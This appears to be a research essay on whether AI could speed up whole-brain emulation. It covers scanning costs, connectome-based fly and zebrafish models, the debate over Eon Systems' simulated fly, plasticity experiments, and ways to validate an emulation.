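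Storing all 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes of raw images would cost $22 billion to $31 billion at the 2023 price of $11 per terabyte that Collins and colleagues use. But researchers have compressed electron microscope images up to 128-fold without making them much harder to trace, and 128-fold compression would reduce the cost to about $200 million.

A faster scan also costs more, because it needs more microscopes, each used for less time. Completing 16,000 microscope-years of scanning in four years would take 4,000 microscopes, costing about $1 billion. Completing it in three months would take 64,000, costing $16 billion at the same price per microscope. Mass production could make each one much cheaper, since the author estimates that its parts would cost $50,000 to $100,000.

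### What AI could speed up

AI can already speed up electron microscopy by selecting which areas need a slow scan. *SmartEM* (Meirovitch, Chandok and colleagues, 2023) describes a microscope that first makes a quick, noisy scan. A neural network then picks out the areas that need more detail, and the beam rescans only those areas slowly. According to a Labroots webinar summary (2026), this reduced beam time sevenfold in worm, mouse and human tissue without making the neurons harder to segment, and imaging an adult worm took eight days instead of about two months.

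Total time falls by less than beam time, because the microscope also has to move the sample, refocus and wait for the neural network. *Analysis of smart imaging runtime* (Athey, Sawmya and colleagues, 2025) gives typical times for each step. With these figures, rescanning a tenth of each image reduces beam time fivefold but makes the whole job only about 2.4 times faster. If the computer analyses one image while the microscope takes the next, the job goes about three times faster.

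SmartEM was designed for common single-beam microscopes. According to Harvard Gazette (2026), it can make them about ten times faster, and further improvements could bring them level with "a very expensive and rare machine". In Athey and colleagues' calculations, a single-beam microscope normally reads one million pixels a second. Ten times that would still be only a twentieth of the best average speed of a 91-beam machine. For scanning a human brain, SmartEM's main benefit would be that many more existing microscopes could contribute.

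AI might save more time by learning to trace neurons in coarser images. Voxels 25 nanometres wide have about 16 times the volume of 10-nanometre ones, so a scan would need only about a sixteenth as many. But the thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across, or two of the larger voxels, so software would have very little detail to trace them by.

AI could also reduce the number of stains needed. Tavakoli and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the locations of certain synaptic proteins from the shape of the tissue alone, and davidad's plan would require doing the same for dozens of proteins. But this would fail for any protein that leaves no visible trace in the tissue's structure, and staining may be most useful for those proteins.

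Better chemistry would help both kinds of microscopy. Eberle and Zeidler (2018), in *Multi-Beam Scanning Electron Microscopy for High-Throughput Imaging in Connectomics Research*, point out that stronger contrast would let an electron microscope spend less time on each pixel. Brighter dyes could shorten exposures in expansion microscopy, where swelling tissue 24-fold in each direction spreads the dye through nearly 14,000 times the original volume and can dim the image.

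Robots would be most useful for preparing the tissue. Each of the 1.2 million blocks would need 1.5 to 2.5 hours of handling, or up to three million hours in total. According to the schedule, robots might cost about as much as the people they replaced, though they could work at night and would probably handle the blocks more consistently. Microscope factories would have to change more, because building 16,000 microscopes at roughly the current output of 300 a year would take over 50 years.

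The biggest gain would come from a fast expansion microscope sharp enough to trace neurons. Building one looks like a hard engineering problem that doesn't require superintelligence, since VIPS already comes close to the necessary speed. Collins and colleagues think an expansion-based map of a human brain might be feasible in 25 to 50 years, though they call this highly uncertain. AI that matched good engineers could shorten that time considerably, but each new design would still need testing on real tissue.

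### Whether there is a better way to read a brain

X-rays pass through thick tissue, so technicians would make far fewer cuts. SYNAPSE, a group of about ten synchrotrons in Asia and the Pacific, has scanned one cubic millimetre a minute and hopes to reach 12. A human brain would take a little over two years at the current speed and about ten weeks at the faster one. But SYNAPSE works at a resolution of 300 nanometres, which shows cells and long-range connections but not individual synapses.

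Other X-ray methods have shown synapses, but only in samples tens of micrometres across, and scanning a human brain at their present speed would take millions of years. Sharper images also require more radiation, which damages the tissue. Researchers have proposed expanding the tissue before scanning it. Expanding it tenfold in each dimension would sharpen SYNAPSE's images from 300 nanometres to an effective 30, but it would also increase the brain's volume 1,000 times, so the scan would take about 190 years even at the faster speed. Using many more X-ray beams in parallel could shorten this. Collins and colleagues recommend exploring such methods before anyone invests heavily in a human connectome.

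DNA barcoding would replace most of the imaging with genetic sequencing. Viruses would give each neuron a unique genetic sequence, and researchers would infer the connections from which sequences occurred together at synapses. A sequence of 30 genetic letters has more than a quintillion possible versions, so there would be enough barcodes, but getting them into the cells is much harder. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a virus that reaches 5% to 20% of brain cells when injected into the blood. Existing barcoding methods can show which regions 100,000 neurons send their axons to, but can map the detailed connections of only a few hundred. They also record little about a synapse's shape or proteins. Like protein barcodes, they need living cells.

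Scanning a living brain would appeal most to the person being scanned. But light scatters in tissue, so even the deepest-reaching light microscopes can resolve individual neurons only 1 to 1.3 millimetres down, while a human brain is about 93 millimetres high. Magnetic resonance imaging reaches the whole brain, but its finest voxels are about 100 micrometres wide. Shrinking them further weakens the signal, which is soon lost in noise.

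According to the schedule, no known channel could carry so much information out of a living brain without damaging it. The main problem is that nobody knows how to get a readable signal from each synapse without harming the tissue and before too many of the synapses change. The amount of information is a smaller problem. Describing every synapse would take about 17 quadrillion bits, by the schedule's estimate. Spread over a year, that is about 540 million bits a second, which a fast home internet connection can carry.

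These limits apply to known methods, and a superintelligence might find other methods. Molecular machines of the kind Bostrom had in mind would work among the neurons, so scattering would matter much less, and no law of physics obviously rules them out. But their designers would have to show that the machines could reach billions of cells in a living animal without disturbing what they were meant to measure.

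## Whether AI could work out how neurons behave and change

To simulate a brain from its wiring map, modellers also need to know how much input each neuron needs before it fires, how quickly a signal fades, and how the connections change with use. The map does not show any of these directly.

### Fast responses and slow changes

For decades, scientists have had working equations for how neurons respond over milliseconds, and even simplified versions reproduce the firing of real cells where recordings exist to check them. They still haven't settled how much detail an emulation needs. A model that divides each neuron into several compartments takes about 100 times as much computing as one that treats it as a single point. Each type of neuron also needs its own settings, and measuring them for every type would be a lot of work.

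The plasticity rules, which cover changes over minutes to weeks, are much less certain. Existing rules reproduce the results of laboratory experiments that stimulate neurons in particular ways, but nobody knows whether the same rules hold during ordinary brain activity. They also usually leave out sleep, hormones and drugs, all of which affect learning. Sleep deprivation, for instance, interferes with how neurons make the proteins they need to store memories.

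The April 2026 schedule points out that people who lose a large amount of brain tissue can often still think and speak, whereas a common sedative can stop someone forming memories. Fast responses therefore seem to tolerate errors better than plasticity does.

Plasticity is also hard to measure, because technicians can see a synapse in full detail only once, after preserving the tissue. They can watch living neurons in a dish over time, but those neurons may not behave as they would in a brain. AI could fit excellent models to data on how synapses change over a week in a normal brain, but hardly any such data exist.

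### What the fly's wiring can predict

The fruit fly has provided the clearest test of how much wiring can explain. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled about 127,400 neurons and gave them all the same simple behaviour:

d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *v*₀)) / *T*

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage, *v*₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and *T* is 20 milliseconds. Whenever a connected neuron fires, the input *g* jumps by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two, then fades over about 5 milliseconds. The jump is upwards if the other neuron is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory, which the researchers inferred using software that predicts each neuron's chemical transmitter. When the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. The researchers were free to choose only the 0.275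 and took the other numbers from earlier studies.

They then switched on the virtual fly's sugar-sensing neurons and checked whether the signal reached a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The signal reached it in every run. When they randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, it got there in only one run out of 100, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

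The largest test covered 106 types of neuron. The researchers engineered flies so that light would activate one type at a time, and checked whether the proboscis moved. The model predicted that 11 types would move the proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four of them did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, but guessing that none would move the proboscis would have been right about 92. A fairer measure is that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that moved it.

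The model was right on 91% of the 164 predictions that the team could check, or 84% without the light experiment. Some of its correct predictions were far from obvious. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and recordings from real flies confirmed this. In the model, three inhibitory neurons blocked the second group.

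The failures also had identifiable causes. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so a neuron that works by inhibiting others has no activity to suppress. This is probably why the model missed the effect of one cell type. The model also got a cell type called Usnea wrong. When the researchers disabled a gene that neurons need to make certain signalling molecules, flies behaved as if Usnea had been switched off. These molecules can act well beyond a single synapse, so they don't appear in the wiring.

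A second model covers the part of the fly's brain that detects visual motion. Lappalainen and colleagues held the wiring of 64 cell types fixed and trained the remaining parameters until the network could detect motion. Eon Systems, which later used the model, says it could then predict neural activity across the motion system. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique on LessWrong of Eon's later claims, accepts that the model's predictions matched recordings from dozens of experiments. This suggests that knowing what a circuit is for can help set its parameters and replace some recordings. The method works well for motion detection, where the task is clear, but would be much harder to apply to a region that stores memories or regulates mood.

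Both are fixed-synapse models, so neither could learn that a smell means food.

### Eon's fly in a simulated body

In March 2026, Eon Systems connected Shiu's model to a simulated fly body. Shiu is now the company's head of engineering. Andregg announced that Eon had "uploaded a fruit fly" with "91% behavior accuracy", but did not explain the figure. It matches the share of correct predictions in the 2024 paper and probably comes from there. If so, it measures how well the brain model predicted the effects of particular neurons before it had a body, not how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

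Eon's technical account is much more careful than the announcement. The simulation alternates between brain and body every 15 milliseconds. Contact with sugar or virtual dust activates the matching sensory neurons, and the signal spreads through the brain model. Software then reads a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a real fly's brain to its body, and converts their activity into instructions such as walking forward, turning or grooming. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. Eon's engineers chose many of the conversions by hand. They also fed in activity from the visual model but describe it as somewhat "decorative", since it barely affects what the fly does.

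The main objection is that the brain model contributes very little to the simulated fly's behavior. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn a command to walk into coordinated steps. Eon's simulation leaves them out. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script telling the body to groom when dusty, eat when it finds sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video. Even Carboncopies, which promotes emulation, suggested that the virtual world may be so simple that only one action makes sense at each moment.

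Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington responded with a model they knew was wrong. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected a worm's wiring to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two, and the fly walked. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia research campus told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that any random network connected to the body in Eon's way might walk too.

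The sphinx is a good warning, but it doesn't prove Turaga's point. Peer reviewers noted that the team had not run the obvious comparisons, such as replacing the worm's wiring with a random or shuffled network. One reviewer also suggested that the worm's circuits, which produce rhythmic crawling, might have supplied a useful rhythm for walking. Eon's method was also probably different. The company says it set the links between brain and body by hand, whereas the sphinx had a trainable network that could learn to walk regardless of what the worm's neurons did.

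Other criticisms were less accurate. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said in a Verge report, reposted by TechYes, that the model lacked details such as neurotransmitters and the strength of connections. Shiu's model does include crude estimates of both.

Eon could answer much of this by running its fly with shuffled wiring, as Shiu and colleagues did with the brain alone. If the fly still found and ate the food, the controllers would be responsible for the behavior. Shiu has accepted that Eon's simulation is not a full copy of a fly and would prefer to call it an embodied model. Kenneth Hayworth, an Eon adviser who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation, said he had advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex.

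Andregg said the motor neurons were missing because nobody had scanned the body belonging to that brain. This obstacle is already shrinking. A map published in *Nature* in June 2026 traces how the fly's nervous system connects with the rest of its body, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. A future model could use real nerve-cord wiring in place of some of the controllers, but its makers would still need to know how those neurons behave.

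### Predicting a whole brain's activity

Another approach is to record as many neurons as possible and train AI to predict what they will do next. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) is a public test of this. The researchers filmed 71,721 neurons in a larval zebrafish for two hours while the fish watched moving patterns, flashes and other scenes. Given a few seconds or a few minutes of activity, a model has to predict the next half-minute for every neuron. Its score is the average difference between predicted and real activity.

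The first models mostly beat simple guesses, but not by much. One of these guesses was that each neuron would do what it had done, on average, when the fish saw the same scene before. When models had only a few seconds of activity to work from, 53 out of 120 runs beat this guess at predicting activity half a minute ahead. Models that could use information from other neurons didn't clearly do better than models that treated each neuron alone, which is odd because neurons in a brain drive each other. The models that used other neurons may have had too little data to work out which neurons influence which.

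AI soon wrote better models for ZAPBench. Google's ERA system uses a language model to rewrite a piece of scientific software, runs and scores the result, then chooses which version to develop next, often over hundreds of attempts. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) report in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* that ERA produced a model that beat all the original ones except at predicting a single step ahead, for which it built a separate model. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model by the standards of late 2026. They say ERA can explore a set of ideas in hours or days that would take people weeks or months.

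A model can forecast well without working like the brain. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) tested this in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, using a simulated zebrafish in which they knew every connection. They used the same kind of AI search to write models of a 36-unit circuit that helps the fish follow moving scenery. They trained the models on three patterns of motion and kept a fourth for testing.

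The best AI-written model had almost ten times less error than standard forecasting methods on familiar patterns, but it did badly on the fourth pattern. It had learned shortcuts that worked for the first three, and its internal connections looked nothing like the circuit's. The researchers then reran the search, revealing how the circuit was organised and which connections existed, but not how strong they were or whether they excited or inhibited. The new model did much better on the fourth pattern. It also correctly inferred most of the missing information, and its error in estimating how the units affected each other was more than 30 times smaller.

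They also found that a score can be misleading when some inputs are missing. When they gave the circuit's true equations no visual input, the equations predicted activity less accurately than simply assuming it would stay at its recent average. The true circuit goes quiet without input, but visual input had kept it active in the recording. Real recordings have the same problem because they don't include measurements of smells, sounds and touch. A contest that ranked models only by their forecasts could therefore reject a correct one.

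This is encouraging for emulation, because researchers can already get the wiring, and AI might infer much of the rest from activity. But the simulated circuit had no noise and no hidden neurons, and the real fish has about 2,000 times as many neurons as the circuit had units. ZAPBench's microscope also took a picture only about once a second and measured calcium, which follows a neuron's firing with a delay, so even a perfect score would reveal little about what happens from one millisecond to the next.

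Google's preliminary wiring data for the same fish now makes it possible to repeat the experiment on a real brain. The most informative result would be whether the wiring still helps a model predict responses to scenes absent from its training data.

AI models of the mouse cover much less of the brain. In a contest called Sensorium, entrants train networks to predict how neurons in the visual cortex respond to videos. Its recordings include fewer than 70,000 neurons, less than 0.1% of those in the mouse's brain. A network can learn how these neurons respond to a given video, but most of the cells that influence them are missing. Such a network is what Zanichelli and colleagues call a simulation, which is useful for checking an emulation but can't replace one. Neither these networks nor the zebrafish models rewire themselves as a brain does when it learns.

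### Why the worm is still unsolved

Schons blames the lack of a convincing digital worm mainly on missing recordings. The best recordings capture only about half of the worm's 302 neurons when it is held still, and less than a third when it can move. They also last only a few minutes. When a neuron fires, modellers often can't tell whether a recorded or an unrecorded neighbour caused it. Holding the worm still makes the recording more complete but prevents the behaviour the model is supposed to explain.

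Computing power isn't the obstacle. A single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, more than six worms' worth.

But missing recordings may be only part of the explanation. Shiu and colleagues cite research finding that the worm's wiring alone is a poor guide to how activity spreads through its nervous system. Neurons also release signals that drift to cells they don't touch. These signals probably also explain the fly model's trouble with Usnea. If they matter as much in mammals, a human emulation would need to include them, and the scan would have to show which cells send and receive them.

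AI could help with both problems. Tracking neurons in a twisting worm is an image-recognition task, so better software might raise the share recorded in a moving worm towards the half that researchers already record in a still one. Finding the hidden signals will probably require interventions, such as using light to activate each neuron in turn and recording how all the others respond. This would test about 91,000 ordered pairs of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues mention proposals of this kind. With data this complete, the worm would be a fair test of AI modelling. If very capable AI still couldn't emulate it convincingly, the prospects for emulating a mouse would look poor.

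### Two ways to learn the plasticity rules

To predict how a brain changes, researchers need many examples of how a neuron of a given type and state changes after receiving particular signals for a particular time. The April 2026 schedule discusses two ways to get them.

One approach is to experiment on cultured neurons, as in the schedule's first stage. Each measurement would cost about $30 to $100 and take 15 to 60 minutes on a microscope.

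The other approach is to simulate the molecules inside a neuron. This doesn't destroy anything, so one run shows every step of a change, whereas an experiment shows only the end. According to the schedule, 10 to 100 times fewer simulations than experiments might therefore be enough. But each simulation takes an enormous amount of computing. The best recent example followed about 1,000 molecules in one dendritic spine, and simulating ten seconds took about 2,400 hours on one processor core. Plasticity takes minutes to hours and involves many more kinds of molecule, so a useful simulation would need 1,000 to 100,000 times as much computing.

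| Measurements | Cost by experiment | Microscopes needed | Cost by simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $5 million | 1 | $200 million to $20 billion |
| 1 million | $100 million | 60 | $20 billion to $2 trillion |
| 10 million | $0.5 to $1 billion | 600 | $200 billion to $20 trillion |
| 100 million | $5 to $10 billion | 6,000 | $2 trillion to $200 trillion |

The author estimates that a simulation costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an experiment, but the schedule's figures allow a range from 200 to about 67,000 times. Even the upper figure may be too low, because it assumes that someone has adapted the software to run on graphics processors, and because each simulated measurement covers one spine while an experiment covers a whole neuron.

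The schedule uses a forecast that the world will have AI chips equivalent to about 40 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2026. Running a million simulations would take all of them between ten days and three years.

Nobody knows how many measurements would be enough. Scientists used a few hundred recordings from one type of synapse to work out a classic plasticity rule, which depends on the order in which two neurons fire. They have fitted detailed models of single signalling pathways using 1,000 to 10,000 measurements. The human brain has perhaps 100 to 1,000 types of neuron, so a million measurements would provide only 1,000 to 10,000 for each type, about as many as researchers have used for one pathway. Neurons have many pathways, so a million looks too few unless different types share most of their rules, which they may well do because they use many of the same proteins. But if the rules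 depend heavily on which types are connected, even 100 million might not be enough.

AI would help with experiments mainly by choosing them well. If it could learn as much from one million measurements as people would from ten million, it would save several hundred million dollars. But the cells would still have to grow, and each remaining measurement would still need chemicals and microscope time.

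AI could reduce the number of simulations needed and the cost of each one. Current methods follow individual molecules in steps of about a microsecond, so simulating one hour of a synapse's activity takes 3.6 billion steps. Most of that detail probably doesn't affect whether the synapse ends up stronger or weaker. A better algorithm might take small steps only when something important is happening, or replace many similar molecules with a single average. If such improvements made each simulation 10,000 times cheaper, simulation would cost about as much as experiments or less, and there would be no need to wait for cells to mature.

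AI research systems are also good at this kind of problem. Aygün and colleagues expect progress to speed up most in fields where a computer can score the answer. Software can score a new simulation method by comparing its results with those of the slow method, and reject it if they differ. An AI could try thousands of ideas this way without a laboratory. A proposed plasticity rule is harder to score, because it has to be checked against living tissue.

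The comparison only shows that the fast simulation matches the slow one. If the slow one omits a protein, or has the wrong value for how tightly two molecules bind, the fast one will repeat the mistake. The spine simulation had about 140 such values, and a complete one would have far more. Researchers would have to get some of them from experiments and confirm the final rules in at least one batch of real neurons. AI is therefore more likely to reduce the number of experiments than to eliminate them. A large reduction seems plausible even before superintelligence, but there is no good evidence yet that a simulation can predict plasticity in a neuron it wasn't built to match.

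### Whether a scan could be enough

Nobody can record most of a mammal's neurons, so emulating a mouse or human brain will depend on working out how the neurons behave from their shape, connections and molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues call this an unsolved problem, partly because very few datasets combine activity and structure from the same animal.

Researchers had extra help in each success so far. Shiu's team started with a circuit that scientists had studied for years and asked fairly simple questions about it. The visual model was given the task it had to perform. In the simulated zebrafish, AI could learn from the activity of every unit. None of these studies predicted a new brain's activity from a scan alone.

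Molecular data could make a large difference, because stains can distinguish synapses that look alike. Davidad's plan relied on AI learning how a neuron's activity depends on its structure and proteins. This relationship probably exists, because a neuron's behaviour must come from its physical structure. It is less certain that the 20 or so proteins technicians can now stain are the right ones, or that 20 are enough.

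A convincing test would need several animals whose neural activity researchers had recorded before scanning their brains. The AI would train on all but one, then predict the last animal's activity from its scan. It should predict how that animal's neurons respond to unfamiliar scenes and what happens when experimenters switch particular neurons on or off. It should also outperform a model that uses the average wiring of the other animals. Otherwise, the AI might have learned only what is typical of the species, which would be enough for a generic emulation but not for an emulation of a particular individual.

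Larval zebrafish are the obvious animals to use, but researchers would need more than one. With a single fish, they could train a model on some brain regions and test it on others, but neighbouring regions share inputs, so this would be an easier test than predicting activity in another fish.

Testing plasticity would take longer, because nobody can scan the same brain before and after it learns. Researchers could instead train one group of animals to avoid a smell, leave another group untrained, and scan both. They would then give an emulation of an untrained animal the same training. If its plasticity rules were right, it should start to avoid the smell, and its synapses should change in roughly the ways that distinguish the two groups. It should also remember this a week later about as well as the trained animals do.

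## How far AI could shorten experiments on living tissue

To develop an emulation, researchers would need living cells and animals, first to learn how neurons change and later to check that a model built from a scan behaves like the brain it came from. AI already saves scientists a lot of time on reading, coding and analysis, but it has had much less effect on laboratory work.

### What AI has sped up so far

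In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they spent most of that time on more research. Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week would let someone do about a fifth more work.

Much of the extra work seems to have produced ideas. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over two years towards later stages such as physical experiments and data collection. The survey used online panels, so it may include too many heavy users of AI. A longer backlog also doesn't mean laboratories have slowed down, since scientists may just be thinking of hypotheses faster.

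Scientists spend some of the time AI saves them checking its output. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it on checking. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu, reports that this share was highest in health and life sciences, where checking a prediction often means doing the experiment.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions and modelled how much AI could speed up different fields. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), says scientists hardly used Claude for most physical tasks. In the model, today's AI could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science, and AI that did everything except the physical work could multiply it by up to 15 or 16. The researchers present these figures as scenarios, not forecasts. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026)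 says laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry.

Even if the automated stages took no time, research could go 16 times faster only if the other stages made up about 6% of the original work. A field that spends half its time on lab work that isn't automated could go at most twice as fast. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT were about reading and writing, so even large gains in those tasks would leave the experiments to do.

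Progress in mathematics doesn't have to wait for experiments on living tissue, because a computer can check a proof. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, describes how OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 manuscripts of results in October 2026. A theory about synapses, by contrast, has to be tested on real synapses.

### Four ways to save laboratory time

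AI could save laboratory time by choosing experiments better, running more of them at once, preventing mistakes and replacing some experiments with simulations.

Protein design gives the clearest measure of how much AI can improve the choice of what to test. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reports that Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 target molecules and succeeded with 14. Such work had previously taken a specialist weeks or months per target. Between 22% and 35% of the designs worked. At 22%, a laboratory that tested ten designs would have about a 92% chance that at least one would work, assuming independent outcomes. If only 1% worked, the laboratory would have to test about 250 designs for the same chance.

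AI would probably be worse at choosing experiments on plasticity, at least at first. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the clearest breakthroughs have come in fields with good existing data, including structural biology, and research on plasticity has very little. DeBardeleben warns that every project in a programme can look sensible while all of them rest on the same mistaken assumption. He recommends reserving some capacity for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the rest. Otherwise, an emulation team might spend a year measuring the same 20 proteins more precisely when it needed to measure a different one.

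Robots could run more experiments at once. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) introduces a common way for AI agents to operate microscopes, liquid-handling machines and robotic arms. Anthropic began developing it with the Janelia research campus, which also works on brain mapping. Connecting a laboratory's equipment usually takes weeks or months, and Anthropic says the standard reduces this to hours or minutes. This saves a lot of time, but mostly only once, because a laboratory doesn't reconnect its equipment for every experiment. Running experiments day and night would help more, since a full week has about four times as many hours as a normal working week.

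Robots are well suited to working with neurons in a dish. The April 2026 schedule estimates that one automated incubator with a liquid-handling machine could look after about 38,000 small wells of cells at a time, or 200,000 a year, so five such systems could make a million measurements in a year. James Zou, who builds AI research systems at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. DeBardeleben expects automated laboratories to help most where specimens and procedures are standard. A robot could stain the same type of cell thousands of times, but operating on a mouse and teaching it a task would need much more skill.

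Preventing mistakes could save more time than faster handling. Suppose a project needs four batches of neurons in sequence and each takes three months. If 30% of batches fail and technicians discover each failure only at the end of the three months, the project should take about 17 months. At a 5% failure rate, it should take less than 13. AI that spotted a contaminated batch in the first week would save time even if it couldn't prevent the contamination. Anthropic says its agents can sometimes recover from equipment errors without help, which would matter most during long overnight experiments.

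Simulation has also become faster. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes how an internal model spent just under four weeks optimising more than 30 open-source programs for predicting and designing biological molecules, making them about four times faster on average. But simulating a plasticity experiment costs at least 200 times as much as doing it, so a fourfold speedup wouldn't make simulation cheaper than the experiment. These programs also mostly predict the structures of molecules and how they bind, not how synapses change.

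Emulations could eventually replace some experiments on living tissue. Schons suggests trying certain experiments on a digital brain before using animals. An early mouse emulation could help researchers choose which experiments to do for the next version, although it would be least reliable on the biology its makers didn't yet understand.

### Waiting for cells and animals

Some delays come from biology, so faster thinking does nothing to shorten them directly.

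| Wait | Approximate length | Ways to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons from stem cells mature | 1 to 3 months | Start new batches every week |
| A mouse grows from conception to adulthood | 3 months | Keep adults ready; add genes with a virus |
| A macaque monkey grows from conception to adulthood | 4 years | Use existing adults |
| Researchers see what a mouse remembers after a month | 1 month | Test many mice at once |

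Laboratories could avoid some of these waits by planning ahead. If technicians started a new batch of neurons every week, the first would still take up to three months, but after that mature cells would always be available within days. The laboratory would discard many unused cells, and it would face the full wait again only when an experiment needed cells with different genes or cells grown under different conditions. The April 2026 schedule includes the full wait for every batch, which is probably too pessimistic for a well-funded project.

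AI might also find chemicals that make neurons mature faster. Researchers would then have to compare the fast-grown neurons with ordinary ones, because an emulation based on abnormal cells could be wrong in ways that are hard to notice.

Planning ahead helps less with experiments on slow learning. To see what a mouse remembers after a month, researchers have to wait a month, however many mice they test. If each experiment depends on the previous result, four experiments take at least four months. Researchers could do much of the early work in smaller animals, since a fruit fly becomes an adult in about ten days and a larval zebrafish is ready for recording within about a week. But they would still have to check which rules also hold in mammals.

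### How many rounds it would take

People who expect a short lag can argue that a superintelligence would need very few trials because it could learn more from existing data and design experiments that test many explanations at once. If each experiment ruled out half of the remaining explanations, ten would be enough to narrow a thousand explanations to one. An experiment that measured hundreds of proteins could rule out far more than half.

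This works only if the right explanation is among those the AI is considering. DeBardeleben accepts that capable AI would make it cheaper to choose experiments and interpret the results, but points out that no model can use a measurement nobody has made. Protein design has far better data, yet the results there show the same limit, with between 65% and 78% of Claude's designs failing to bind. A superintelligence would do better, but it would also face biology that nobody has described.

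More thinking can also stop producing new ideas. DeBardeleben cites Pal and colleagues' study of an AI system that generated concepts over as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, it was still finding new connections but no longer moving further from its starting point. Results from one system are weak evidence about superintelligence, but they show why an experiment may at some point be more useful than further reasoning.

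Suppose that each round of experiments has a fixed chance *q* of revealing something that makes another round necessary. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − *q*). If a round takes three months, the totals are:

| Chance that another round is needed | Expected rounds | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6 months |
| 80% | 5 | 15 months |
| 90% | 10 | 2.5 years |
| 97.5% | 40 | 10 years |

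Today's neuroscientists know little about how synapses change over weeks, so a 90% chance of an unwelcome surprise in each round of experiments might be realistic for them. AI should lower that chance, because it could anticipate some of the surprises and measure more things in each round. A ten-year delay would require an unwelcome surprise in nearly every round, so one to three years of experiments seems more likely. Rounds that test learning over several months would take longer, perhaps doubling these times.

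### How anyone would know that an emulation is right

Researchers could test a mouse emulation fairly thoroughly. They could teach a mouse to run a maze, scan its brain and see whether the emulation still knew the route. They could also follow a hundred mice of the same inbred strain and check whether the emulation learned and forgot at a similar rate. An emulation running at five times natural speed would cover a laboratory mouse's lifespan of about two years in about five months.

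Tests on mice or monkeys can't show whether the method preserves language or plans that stretch over years, but monkey brains are much more like ours than mouse brains are. A macaque brain has about six billion neurons in roughly 90 cubic centimetres. The 64,000 fast microscopes needed to scan a human brain in three months could image a macaque's in about a week. Preparing the tissue and testing the emulation would take longer, but a team that had already built the microscopes would have little reason to skip the macaque test to save time.

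Testing a human emulation is harder because the scan destroys the original brain, so the team would have to collect any comparison data it might need while the donor was alive. It could record interviews, reaction times, puzzle-solving and habits, but very little activity from individual neurons. According to Schons, implanted electrode arrays usually record up to 1,000 neurons at a time, about one in every 86 million in the brain, and damage the surrounding tissue.

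Private memories would make a good test of an emulation. The donor could answer questions about events that appear in no diary or photograph, and someone outside the team could keep the answers sealed until the emulation was running. A language model that had only learned the donor's style would do badly. The donor should answer the same questions twice, a month apart, because people are not perfectly consistent. If the donor gave the same answer 90% of the time, a good emulation should match the donor's answers about 90% of the time too. If an emulation's true rate was only 85%, the team could easily miss the difference with 100 questions but would probably notice it with 1,000.

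The engineers would need several sets of questions, because if the emulation failed the first set and they adjusted it until it passed, that set would no longer be a fair test. They would learn very little by asking the emulation whether it felt like the donor, since it could judge only by its own memories, including any that the scan had changed.

Changes over months are the hardest to check. The donor isn't there to live through the same period, and even two perfect copies would diverge once they had different experiences. At best, the team could show that the emulation changed no more than living people do, but few living people have been through anything similar. If an emulation became depressed in its third month, its plasticity rules might be wrong, or it might be reacting normally to losing its body.

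At five times natural speed, an emulation would take about ten weeks to live through a year and two years to live through a decade. Running several copies would show how much they varied but wouldn't shorten those two years. A human emulation could therefore be running, and even convince the donor's family, years before anyone had good evidence that it would stay the same person. The lag would be much shorter if measured to the first running emulation than to the first one people could trust.

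A generic emulation would be easier to check, because researchers could compare it with any number of living people. It should tire, learn lists of words and forget them at ordinary human rates.

### Rules on animals and human tissue

Approval for animal experiments does not have to take long. In the European Union, authorities normally have 40 working days to decide on a project, and an approval can last for up to five years. If one approval covered many rounds of experiments, the team would wait about two months only once, before the first round. EU law is stricter about monkeys and generally allows experiments on them only if no other species would serve the purpose.

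Most rules on brains from dead donors are about consent. The main US regulations on human research subjects cover only living people, so they would not apply to a brain donated for use after death, although the donation itself would need valid consent. English law also requires consent. But tests done before the donor's death would involve a living person, and implanting electrodes just to check a future emulation would need an ethics committee's approval.

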